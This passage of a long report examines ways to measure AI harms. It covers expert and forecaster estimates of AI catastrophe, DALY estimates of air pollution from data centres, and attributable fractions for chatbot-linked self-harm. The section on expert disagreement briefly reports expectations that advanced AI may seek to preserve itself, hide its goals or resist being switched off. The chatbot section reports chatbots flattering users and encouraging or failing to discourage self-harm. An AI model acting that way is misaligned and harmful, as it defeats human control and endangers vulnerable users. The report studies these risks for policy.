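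Passing a cost-benefit test is also easier than ranking first. If the package saved 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, each life saved would cost about $80,000. That is cheap for the American government, but the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that malaria nets could save a life for about $5,000. A donor who cares only about people alive now might therefore choose the nets, unless some part of the package, such as AI safety research, is much more effective than the rest. Counting future generations would affect that donor's choice more than the government's.

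### Where the probabilities come from

Most published probabilities come from asking people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the largest survey, appeared in a journal in October 2025 but reports answers from October 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results of a 2024 round as still to come.

A second source is forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts together with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. It now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the recruitment of 339 experts for it, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

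Two smaller studies reused the AI researchers' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard University. Kauk (2026) asked AI systems the same question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

| Study | Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
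| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any date | 5 per cent |
| 2022 tournament | 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3 per cent |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10 per cent of people within five years | 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, 10 per cent if rapid |
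| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Harvard audience, paper of March 2026 | Nearly the same as the AI researchers | 40–60 per cent |
| Kauk | 241 language models, November 2026 | The same as the AI researchers | 10 per cent |

The 2026 panel's figures depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. To get one overall probability, a funder would have to decide how likely each scenario is.

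The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups on the panel expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The superforecasters' forecasts had shifted about twice as much as the experts'.

The experts on the panel think a smaller disaster is much more likely. They gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Some forecasters expected such events to frighten governments into acting before anything worse happened. If they are right, people would have some chance to learn from smaller disasters, and the argument from irreversibility would be somewhat weaker.

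*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In a University of Queensland statement (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, said the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. Noetel and his colleagues also report that the experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5 per cent likely to cause such outcomes. The 2026 forecasting panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 per cent even with rapid progress, but its question defined a catastrophe as the deaths of a tenth of humanity. "Catastrophic" can cover much smaller events, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

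The AI researchers also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. Kauk calculates that the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. A funder who uses the mean will therefore see a much larger risk than one who uses the median.

Estimates depend just as much on who is asked. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of its high estimate. The language models' similar estimates of about 10 per cent add little evidence because, in Kauk's view, the models are probably repeating published polls and other human writing.

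### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' P(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field cites one prominent researcher at 99 per cent and another at close to zero. The survey asked 111 people, mostly academics but also some engineers and AI safety researchers, how far they agreed with nine statements.

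Respondents' answers fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that would never have goals of its own and that its users could always switch off. The other expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and saw them as agents that people might fail to control. The groups also disagreed about how soon anyone should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists, but 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

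Field also found that the least worried people tended to know the least about safety research. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

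Ignorance of safety concepts may be the main reason for scepticism about catastrophic AI risks, but the evidence is thin. Familiarity with one central safety concept had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate these risks, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reverse. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings might have had more effect, although one passage is a weak test.

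If experts disagree because they have different ideas of what AI is, more polls will mostly show the same split. Experiments on whether AI systems hide their goals or resist being switched off would be more useful, because the two sides expect different results.

### Probabilities without observed frequencies

The main objection to all these numbers is that they aren't based on observed frequencies. If a researcher gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, nobody can use past cases to show that the figure should have been 1 or 20 per cent.

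Inconsistencies in people's answers strengthen the objection. Grace and colleagues found that 47 per cent of researchers gave more than a 10 per cent chance to extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. When they asked another group only about cases in which people failed to control AI, the share was 51 per cent, although it should have been no higher because the first question already included those cases. Chance could explain that small gap, but not some of the other inconsistencies. The same researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect them to be able to do every job until 2116. In the 2022 tournament's research, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the organisers asked. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the researchers'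 predictions as a reliable guide.

Shulman and Thornley reply that people can use near misses, statistical models and trends in technology to estimate a risk that lacks a long record of cases. They add that the estimates often only need to exceed a low threshold. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the lowest figure in the table of studies, is roughly 1 in 2,000 per decade. That is above the probability below which Risk B would have lost first place in the invented example, and extinction would kill eight times as many people as Risk B.

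They have a better answer for pandemics than for loss of control, which has no comparable historical record. Outbreaks as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. They calculate that preventing outbreaks of that size would be enough to justify the cost of their pandemic measures.

Forecasters have a short record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 2022 tournament against 38 questions that now have answers and found that participants had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters most of all. This is a limited reason to give the superforecasters' low figure less weight, since someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep it under control.

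The strongest reply to the objection is that declining to estimate also sets a priority. A funder who won't estimate the probability of loss of control still has to divide the budget, and if only measured harms qualify, loss of control gets nothing. The funder has in effect treated its probability as zero, which is harder to defend than most of the estimates in the table. Funding only measured harms would also hurt the public health side, because nobody has yet measured how much depression chatbots cause.

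But this doesn't show that any particular estimate is right, and a funder who distrusts single numbers can use a range. The usual defence of expected value also fits extinction badly, because it relies on results averaging out over many gambles, and humanity can go extinct only once.

Even if researchers agreed on a risk's probability, a funder using this method would still need an estimate of tractability, or how far another $10 million would lower the risk. None of the medians in the table measures this. In the invented example, an error in tractability could reverse the ranking as easily as an error in probability, and for loss of control there is much less published evidence on tractability than on probability.

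## How would the harm AI does today be counted in DALYs?

Epidemiologists can assess harms that have already happened using records of death and illness instead of opinions about probability. The DALY puts death and illness on one scale, so an official can compare a hazard that kills a few young people with one that leaves many older people short of breath. Among the near-term harms of AI, air pollution from powering data centres is the easiest to convert into DALYs, because researchers have studied for decades how dirty air raises death rates. Self-harm and biased triage are harder to convert, and some harms, such as fraud, can barely be measured in DALYs.

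### How the DALY works

A DALY total has two parts, years of life lost (YLL) and years lived with disability (YLD). Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, give the formulas:

- DALYs = YLL + YLD
- YLL = number of deaths at each age × remaining life expectancy at that age
- YLD = number of people with the condition × its disability weight

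If a condition lasts less than a year, researchers also multiply by the fraction of the year it lasts. Suppose 1,000 people have an illness with a disability weight of 0.2. They lose 200 healthy years if it lasts all year, and 40 if it lasts 73 days.

The remaining life expectancy comes from a reference life table, which lists how many more years a person of each age could expect to live. Most burden figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project. Since its 2010 edition, its researchers have built the table from the longest remaining life expectancy recorded at each age in any country. *Differing Methods and Definitions Influence DALY estimates*, a study of epilepsy in South Africa, gives the 2010 figure at birth as 86.02 years for both sexes. A death at a given age therefore counts as the same number of lost years everywhere. If researchers used local tables,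 a death in a poor country would count as fewer lost years because people there tend to die younger.

Disability weights run from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (as bad as being dead). A panel of public health experts set them in 1993, and a small group of health professionals revised them in 1996. For the 2010 study, researchers asked the public, using household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and an online survey. They described two imaginary people with different limitations and asked which one was healthier.

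Some weights changed a great deal as a result. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* compares the 1990 and 2010 lists. The weight for untreated terminal cancer fell from 0.809 to 0.519 and the weight for infertility from 0.180 to 0.011, while the weight for severe diarrhoea rose from 0.119 to 0.281.

The 2010 study also dropped age weighting and discounting. Age weighting had given less value to years lost by the very young and the old. Critics objected that the weights had no empirical basis and did not reflect what society values, according to *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years*. Discounting had given less value to years further in the future, as economists do with money. Economists still often discount when they compare the cost-effectiveness of treatments, commonly at 3 per cent a year.

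These conventions can change how two AI harms compare. On the 2010 table, a child who dies at 14 loses at least 72 years of life, while an older person who dies from air pollution might lose 16. Without discounting, the child's death counts for 4.5 times as much. Discounting at 3 per cent reduces the 72 years to about 30 and the 16 to about 13, so the child's death counts for only 2.3 times as much.

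Illness and death also enter the total at different times. *The Global Burden of Mental, Neurological and Substance Use Disorders* explains that since 2010, researchers have calculated YLD from everyone who is ill in a given year, not only from new cases. A teenager who stays depressed for ten years adds a little to each year's burden, but a death adds all the lost years of life in the year it occurs. A new harm that mostly causes long illnesses will therefore look small at first.

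### From electricity to deaths

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*, estimates how many deaths American data centres cause through air pollution. The researchers divided the electricity that data centres used in 2023, about 176 terawatt-hours, among 14 regions of the grid. If data centres used 5 per cent of a region's electricity, the researchers assigned them 5 per cent of the pollution from its power stations. They then added pollution from the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts, assuming that these emit a tenth of what their permits allow.

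To work out who breathes the pollution, they then used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that estimates how pollutants spread from their sources to each county. The main concern is PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Power stations emit some of these directly, and others form in the air from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, often far downwind.

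Finally, the model converts exposure into deaths with a formula based on studies of how death rates differ with pollution. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, uses a different air model but the same kind of formula:

extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × increase in PM2.5))

The number β measures how dangerous the particles are. Han and colleagues use 0.00639 for their low estimate and 0.01133 for their high one. In a hypothetical county with 10,000 deaths a year, an increase in particles of 0.01 micrograms per cubic metre would cause between 0.6 and 1.1 extra deaths a year. No doctor could identify which deaths were the extra ones. The national figure is the sum of many such small numbers.

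For 2023 that sum was 433 deaths, with a range of 320 to 546. Power stations accounted for 401 of them and backup generators for 32. For 2028, Han and colleagues project 705 deaths if data centres grow slowly and 1,262 if they grow fast.

### From deaths to DALYs

Han and colleagues report deaths, illnesses and dollars, so converting their results to DALYs requires choosing a number of years lost per death. This step is standard. For example, Gronlund, Humbert and colleagues (2014) used a number of DALYs per death to estimate the harm done by each kilogram of PM2.5.

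Estimates of the years lost per death can vary even for the same country and year. *Burden of Disease Due to Ambient Particulate Matter in Germany* (Tobollik, Kienzler and colleagues, 2022) compares several institutions' figures for 2018. The European Environment Agency's figures work out at about 11 years lost per death, and the Global Burden of Disease study's at about 16. The agency used German life expectancy instead of the reference table, and the two institutions counted different causes of death. *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths and 232 million lost healthy years worldwide to air pollution in 2023, or about 29 years per death, including years lost to illness.

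Sixteen years of life lost per death is a reasonable figure for the United States for comparing data centres with other hazards in the Global Burden of Disease study. A lower alternative is 11.5 years. Using either figure means assuming that Americans who die from air pollution are about as old as Germans who do.

| Year and scenario | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Deaths (range) | DALYs at 16 years per death | DALYs at 11.5 years per death |
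|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 (320–546) | 6,900 (5,100–8,700) | 5,000 (3,700–6,300) |
| 2028, slow growth | 325 | 705 (529–880) | 11,300 (8,500–14,100) | 8,100 (6,100–10,100) |
| 2028, fast growth | 580 | 1,262 (947–1,576) | 20,200 (15,200–25,200) | 14,500 (10,900–18,100) |

These totals include only deaths. Brief illnesses would add little. Han and colleagues project about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms in 2028 if growth is fast. If each case lasted one day and had the 2010 asthma weight of 0.132, they would add about 220 DALYs. Chronic disease would add more. The 2019 totals in *Burden of disease in Germany attributed to ambient particulate matter pollution* come to about 21 DALYs per death once illness is included. At that rate, the American figure for 2023 would be about 9,100 DALYs.

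The ranges in the table are too narrow, because they mainly reflect the two values of β, and other choices can matter more. For Germany in 2018, the estimates that Tobollik and colleagues compared range from 15,652 to 63,100 deaths, for the same population and similar pollution levels. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that COBRA's emissions data assume the regulations in force in May 2018, and they leave chip factories out of their national totals.

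Muller's results give some support to Han and colleagues' estimate for 2023. He estimates that data centres used 251 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and caused $4.59 billion of damage through air pollution. Since he counts only deaths and values each at about $10 million, that implies roughly 460 deaths. Per unit of electricity, this is about a quarter below Han and colleagues' figure. The two estimates use different air models and electricity data, but both rely on the same kind of research linking PM2.5 to mortality, so their agreement is weaker evidence for that link.

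Either figure is small compared with the total harm from air pollution. *Comprehensive insights into the disease burden linked to air pollution exposure* (Lin, Quan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that outdoor PM2.5 caused about 57,100 American deaths in 2019, so data centres would account for less than 1 per cent. But the harm is uneven. Han and colleagues found that the health cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average. Several of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal-fired power stations supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

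All these national estimates include data centres that do no AI work, such as those that mine cryptocurrency. Muller attributes 15 per cent of the electricity to AI, using a figure from the International Energy Agency. Applying that share to the 2023 estimate would attribute about 65 deaths and 1,000 DALYs to AI. This is a rough figure because it depends on how much of a shared facility's pollution is attributed to AI.

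Attribution is simpler for a site built for AI. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Satellite measurements showed that nitrogen dioxide near the turbines was about 50% higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of the previous two years. The paper used a list of the turbines and their emission rates to estimate 4.4 deaths a year, or 8.5 using a more recent study of how PM2.5 affects mortality. At 16 years lost per death, that is 70 to 140 DALYs a year from one site. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate leaves out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

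Mississippi allowed the turbines, but about 82 per cent of the estimated deaths occur in other states. Around 116,000 people live where nitrogen dioxide rose most, and three quarters of them are Black. The standard DALY values a year of their lives the same as anyone else's unless an equity weight is added.

The burden will probably grow. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that American data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. If each terawatt-hour caused as many deaths as Han and colleagues project for 2028, the total would be about 1,400 deaths, or 22,500 DALYs. A cleaner grid would reduce that total, but on-site turbines could raise it. Those at Southaven without modern controls emit more than twice as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as the grid does when it meets extra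 demand. Han and colleagues left on-site turbines out of their national estimate because such turbines were still uncommon, but Qiang and colleagues report that the gas-fired capacity planned to power data centres directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026.

### Harms that DALYs miss

The people who chose the 2010 disability weights compared only health. Turner and colleagues explain that the weights exclude wider losses of well-being, and that critics think this undervalues permanent disabilities such as blindness. The hospital study in India gives cataract blindness a weight of 0.600 in 1990, while its nearest equivalent in 2010 was 0.195. People who can't see may be in good health, but the lower weight leaves out much of what they have lost.

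Many of AI's other harms have no disability weight. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which led officials to wrongly accuse thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. The families lost money and were treated unequally, but a DALY count would record no loss for those who stayed healthy. The same is true of a pensioner whose savings go to a scammer with a cloned voice, a patient whose records leak, or citizens who lose political influence because their government uses AI to watch its opponents.

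Vei and colleagues propose a different way to rank harms, using only their order of severity and not how much worse one is than another. They argue that numerical data on AI harms are too scarce and inconsistent to support more. They applied this method to incidents in a public database and calculated how unevenly severe harm was spread across its categories. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and they concluded that both needed urgent attention. With DALYs, physical harm would probably rank high and political harm close to zero. But a funder can't use a severity ranking to judge whether ten severe cases matter more than a thousand moderate ones, as they could with a DALY total.

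Defenders of the DALY could reply that losing money, work or rights eventually makes people ill, so researchers could model those health effects and add them to the count. Job loss is a good test because economists have linked employment records to deaths. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter followed workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. Among men who had been with their employer for a long time, death rates were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after the loss, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier.

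If 100,000 such men lost their jobs to AI, they would lose a combined 100,000 to 150,000 years of life. That is at least 14 times the 2023 estimate for all American data centres, so a total that left out job loss could miss most of the harm.

Putting that number in a table would be risky, though. Long-serving men in Pennsylvania decades ago may be a poor guide to what would happen to young translators or call centre staff. Christopher Ruhm, another economist, compared American states over two decades and found that total death rates fell when unemployment rose, although suicides increased. A modeller who used Ruhm's result would conclude that unemployment caused by AI saves lives. His result and the Pennsylvania one could both be correct, because losing a job can harm the person who loses it while a weaker economy reduces other causes of death, such as traffic accidents.

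Even a perfect model would count only part of the loss. Someone who spent ten years in worse-paid work but stayed healthy would add nothing to the total. Turner and colleagues mention a broader unit, the wellbeing-adjusted life year, which could include that person's unhappiness. But using it would make AI harder to compare with tobacco or air pollution, whose burdens researchers usually express in DALYs. There is also much less evidence connecting the loss of privacy or political control with later illness.

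The reply is partly right, because modelling can add some of the health effects of job loss as a separate estimate with its assumptions stated. But DALYs still can't count the loss of a livelihood or a right itself, because that loss is not a health problem.

### A total for AI

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a total DALY estimate for AI. Researchers could estimate some parts now, but others lack basic data:

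- Air pollution from data centres: an estimate is possible now. For the United States in 2023 it is roughly 5,000 to 9,000 DALYs for all data centres, of which AI caused only a part.
- Self-harm linked to chatbots: the years lost per death are easy to calculate. About 96 deaths at age 14 would equal the 6,900 DALYs from data centres. Nobody knows how many deaths chatbots have caused.
- Biased triage: a hospital with good records could estimate how much harm its own software does through delayed care. A national figure would also require a list of which hospitals use which software.
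- Depression and dependence: researchers have a disability weight for depression, but no national survey that links it to AI use. Emotional dependence on a chatbot has no established weight.
- Job loss: researchers could calculate scenarios, but they would first have to assume how many people lost work because of AI and how their health would respond.

An AI-assisted pandemic and loss of control add nothing to today's burden because neither has happened. Adding up only the harms that researchers can measure now would misstate the burden of AI. Air pollution from data centres would dominate that total, mainly because environmental scientists already had good models of air pollution.

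### Net and gross harm

AI also prevents illness, for instance when software helps an emergency department treat the sickest patients sooner. Turner and colleagues define the DALYs that an intervention averts as the burden without it minus the burden with it. If triage software prevented 1,000 DALYs through faster treatment and caused 200 by underrating how sick some patients were, its gross harm would be 200 DALYs and its net effect would be 800 DALYs averted.

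A hospital deciding whether to keep the software needs the net figure, because switching it off would add 800 DALYs. A regulator deciding whether to make the supplier fix it needs the gross figure, because a fix could avert up to 200 more DALYs. The patients whom the software underrates may also get none of the benefit, and the net figure doesn't show their losses separately.

A net figure for AI as a whole would be even harder to produce than a gross one, because researchers would have to estimate all the illness AI prevents as well as all it causes, and compare the result with an imagined world without AI. Muller makes a rough comparison of harm and benefit in money. He attributes $3.7 billion of damage from pollution and greenhouse gases in 2025 to AI, and calculates that this would be 2.4 per cent of the benefit if AI raised economic output by 0.5 per cent. That comparison is relevant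 to whether society should build data centres at all, but economic output is not a measure of health, and the people who breathe the pollution may receive little of the economic gain.

It matters much less for how to run them, because companies can often reduce the harm and keep the benefit. Qiang and colleagues calculate that fitting new turbines with a standard device for removing nitrogen oxides from exhaust would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times the device's cost over 30 years. The damage prevented falls below the cost if regulators count only the months a turbine spends at one site, or only the harm within the state.

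Han and colleagues simulated a cheaper option, in which one technology company moved computing work between its 13 American sites according to how much harm each site's electricity was doing at the time. If each site could use up to 50 per cent more power than normal, estimated health costs fell by about 26 per cent and electricity costs by 3 per cent, with no change in the total amount of computing.

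## How much of a harm can be attributed to AI?

Researchers could convert air pollution from data centres into DALYs because they already knew roughly how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for chatbots. Many people who kill themselves will have used one, because so many people do, and some of them would have died anyway. Epidemiologists handle this problem with the population attributable fraction, the share of cases in a population that would not have happened without a given exposure.

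### Levin's formula

Morton Levin, an American epidemiologist, published the usual formula in 1953 while studying lung cancer:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. A relative risk of 1 means the exposure makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the risk.

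The example below uses invented numbers. In a country with a million young people, 100 would kill themselves each year if chatbots did not exist. One young person in five confides in a chatbot.

| | Relative risk 1.1 | Relative risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides among 800,000 non-users | 80 | 80 |
| Suicides among 200,000 users | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 102 | 98 |
| Effect of chatbots | 2 of the 102 deaths, or about 2 per cent, are attributable to them | 2 of the 100 expected deaths, or 2 per cent, are prevented |

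If a fifth of young people use chatbots and the relative risk is 0.9, Levin's formula gives about −2 per cent, which means that chatbots would prevent some deaths. A survey of how many young people use chatbots therefore can't show whether chatbots cause or prevent deaths overall, because nobody has measured their effect on risk.

Even two per cent would be about 98 deaths in a country with 5,000 suicides a year among young people. If most of the dead were teenagers, they would lose about as many years of life as all the people killed by pollution from American data centres in 2023.

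The pollution estimates also use an attributable fraction. Everyone breathes the air, so p is 1 and the formula simplifies to (RR − 1) ÷ RR. If the relative risk grows exponentially with pollution, this fraction equals 1 − e^(−β × increase in PM2.5), which Muller and other researchers multiply by the normal number of deaths.

Patients can't avoid biased triage software either, so p is also 1 within a hospital that uses it. When everyone is exposed, a relative risk of 1.1 would make 9 per cent of cases attributable to the exposure, instead of 2 per cent.

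Researchers can also take the share of people who died who had used a chatbot and multiply it by (RR − 1) ÷ RR. In the example, 22 of the 102 had used one, and the answer is again about 2 per cent. Coroners could find out how many had used a chatbot by examining their phones. Researchers would still need the relative risk, because finding chatbot conversations on a fifth of the phones would be unremarkable in a country where a fifth of young people have such conversations.

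### The evidence on chatbots and self-harm

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" (quoted in Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). ChatGPT had around 850 million weekly users that December, so this is about 1.3 million people a week.

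This count covers people who bring suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. Some had those thoughts long before they opened it, and a good reply may have kept some of them alive.

Surveys provide a value for p, the proportion of people exposed. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health (November 2026) reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* puts the figure at 19.2 per cent and adds that most of them do not tell their parents. An earlier national study, which Brown University School of Public Health (2025) helped conduct, found about one in eight. If the relative risk were 1.1, that rise in use alone would increase the attributable fraction from 1.2 to 1.9 per cent.

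GAO also notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, and that experts consider general-purpose chatbots potentially dangerous for this purpose. Their concern is plausible, since these chatbots tend to agree with users instead of challenging them, but the warning doesn't include a relative risk.

Researchers know more about what chatbots reply than about what happens to the people who read the replies. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported tests in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Missing referrals are reasonable to fix, but to estimate how many deaths they cause, researchers would need to know how many users would have followed a referral and how many of those it would have saved.

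The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) reports a link between asking AI health questions and poor mental health, based on data from nearly 100,000 young adults in 2023 and 2024. About 47 per cent of those who asked AI health questions screened positive for depression, compared with 38 per cent of those who did not. After adjustment for age, sex, race and socioeconomic status, the odds of depression were 46 per cent higher and the odds of anxiety 52 per cent higher among those who asked.

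These results do not establish that AI caused the difference in depression, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of depression that AI causes. Even if AI did cause the difference, putting 1.46 into Levin's formula, with 19 per cent of young people exposed, would overstate that share at 8 per cent. The 1.46 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the relative risk when a condition is common. Using the ratio of the two percentages, 1.24, would roughly halve the result.

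Yusen Zhai, who led the study, says the cause could run in either direction. Anxious people may turn to AI as a first step towards help. Or they may keep asking it for reassurance as new doubts occur to them, and the repetition may make the worry worse. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it covered health questions in general, not emotional support or suicide.

The same figures show how easily a false link between chatbots and suicide could arise if distressed people are more likely to use chatbots. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone, and depression makes a person five times as likely to die by suicide. If 47 per cent of users and 38 per cent of non-users are depressed, users will still die by suicide at 1.14 times the rate of non-users, a higher ratio than the 1.1 in the invented example.

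Harm is easier to attribute to smoking than to AI. Tempest-Walters (2026) notes in *Toward AI epidemiology* that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found lung cancer 9 to 30 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If a fifth of a population smoked, smoking would account for 62 per cent of its lung cancers even at the lower figure. Other differences between smokers and non-smokers would have to be enormous to explain such a ratio, so governments could act before anyone understood how smoke damages cells. An epidemiologist who found a relative risk of 1.1 for chatbots would have far less reason to be confident that chatbots caused the harm.

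Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a trend without a relative risk. They asked in how many conversations Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. They calculated the number of conversations by multiplying the estimated number of American chatbot users by OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, and took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

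| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with bad replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with bad replies | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

On these estimates, each conversation became safer, but the number of bad replies grew by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating", though that label was weighted at only 59 per cent in their model, with "unclassifiable" at 32 per cent. The estimates assume that other chatbots, such as Gemini and Character.AI, attract the same share of suicidal users as ChatGPT and answer them equally well. Companion chatbots designed to agree with teenagers could easily be worse. The estimates also count bad replies, not harm. A bad reply may do no damage, and months of conversation may harm a user even if no single reply would fail a test.

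### Why AI is hard to study this way

Suicide is rare, so a small relative risk would be hard to detect even if chatbots never changed. In the invented country, researchers would need to observe about 5,100 suicides to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.1. That means following 50 million people for a year. Depression is much more common. If a tenth of teenagers became depressed each year, a study of about 45,000 teenagers would be enough. This is one reason to start with depression, as Parikh and colleagues propose.

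But chatbots can change while researchers are studying them. Mengesha and colleagues infer from OpenAI's tests that ChatGPT's default model gave bad replies in about 60 per cent of difficult conversations about suicide until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent by the end of the year. A teenager who joined a 12-month study that January would, for this purpose, have used three different products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) attributes the October update to work with more than 170 mental health experts. The company has since worked on recognising risks that only become clear over time. By the time researchers publish a relative risk, the chatbot they studied may no longer be available.

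An average relative risk can also conceal differences between products. A relative risk of 1.1 could mean that every chatbot is slightly harmful, or that a tenth of users talk to one product that doubles their risk and the rest come to no harm. The attributable fraction is 2 per cent in both cases, but in the second a regulator could prevent all the attributable deaths by fixing one product.

If chatbots help some users and harm others, the average relative risk may even be 1. Suppose that, of the 20 users in the invented example who would have died without chatbots, half belong to a group whose risk rises by 40 per cent and half to a group whose risk falls by 40 per cent. Chatbots then cause four deaths and prevent four. The attributable fraction is zero because it measures net harm, which leaves out the four deaths that chatbots caused.

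Personalisation makes such differences hard to find. Because no two users have the same conversations, researchers would have to read or classify what the chatbot wrote, not just sort people by app.

People who never open a chatbot may be affected too. A teenager's friends might withdraw from her because they prefer their AI companions, or pass on what a chatbot told them. Levin's formula uses non-users' risk as the baseline for what would happen without AI, so it underestimates the attributable fraction if AI has raised that risk as well. Suppose that in the invented country chatbots raise users' risk by 10 per cent and non-users' risk by 5 per cent. There would be 106 suicides, six of which would not have happened without chatbots, so the true attributable fraction is nearly 6 per cent. A study that compared users with non-users would put it below 1 per cent.

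If a developer released a chatbot safety update in one country several months before another, researchers could estimate the update's effect by comparing the change in suicide attempts in the two countries, counting both users and non-users. This estimate would not capture the full effect of chatbots, but it is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

### What incident databases count

Without such studies, journalists and policymakers often turn to databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm and groups those about the same event. By October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, but quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, who attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny.

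*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why incident counts can't measure risk. A count depends on how often AI causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If reported chatbot incidents double, chatbots may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or a lawsuit may have led journalists to look for similar stories.

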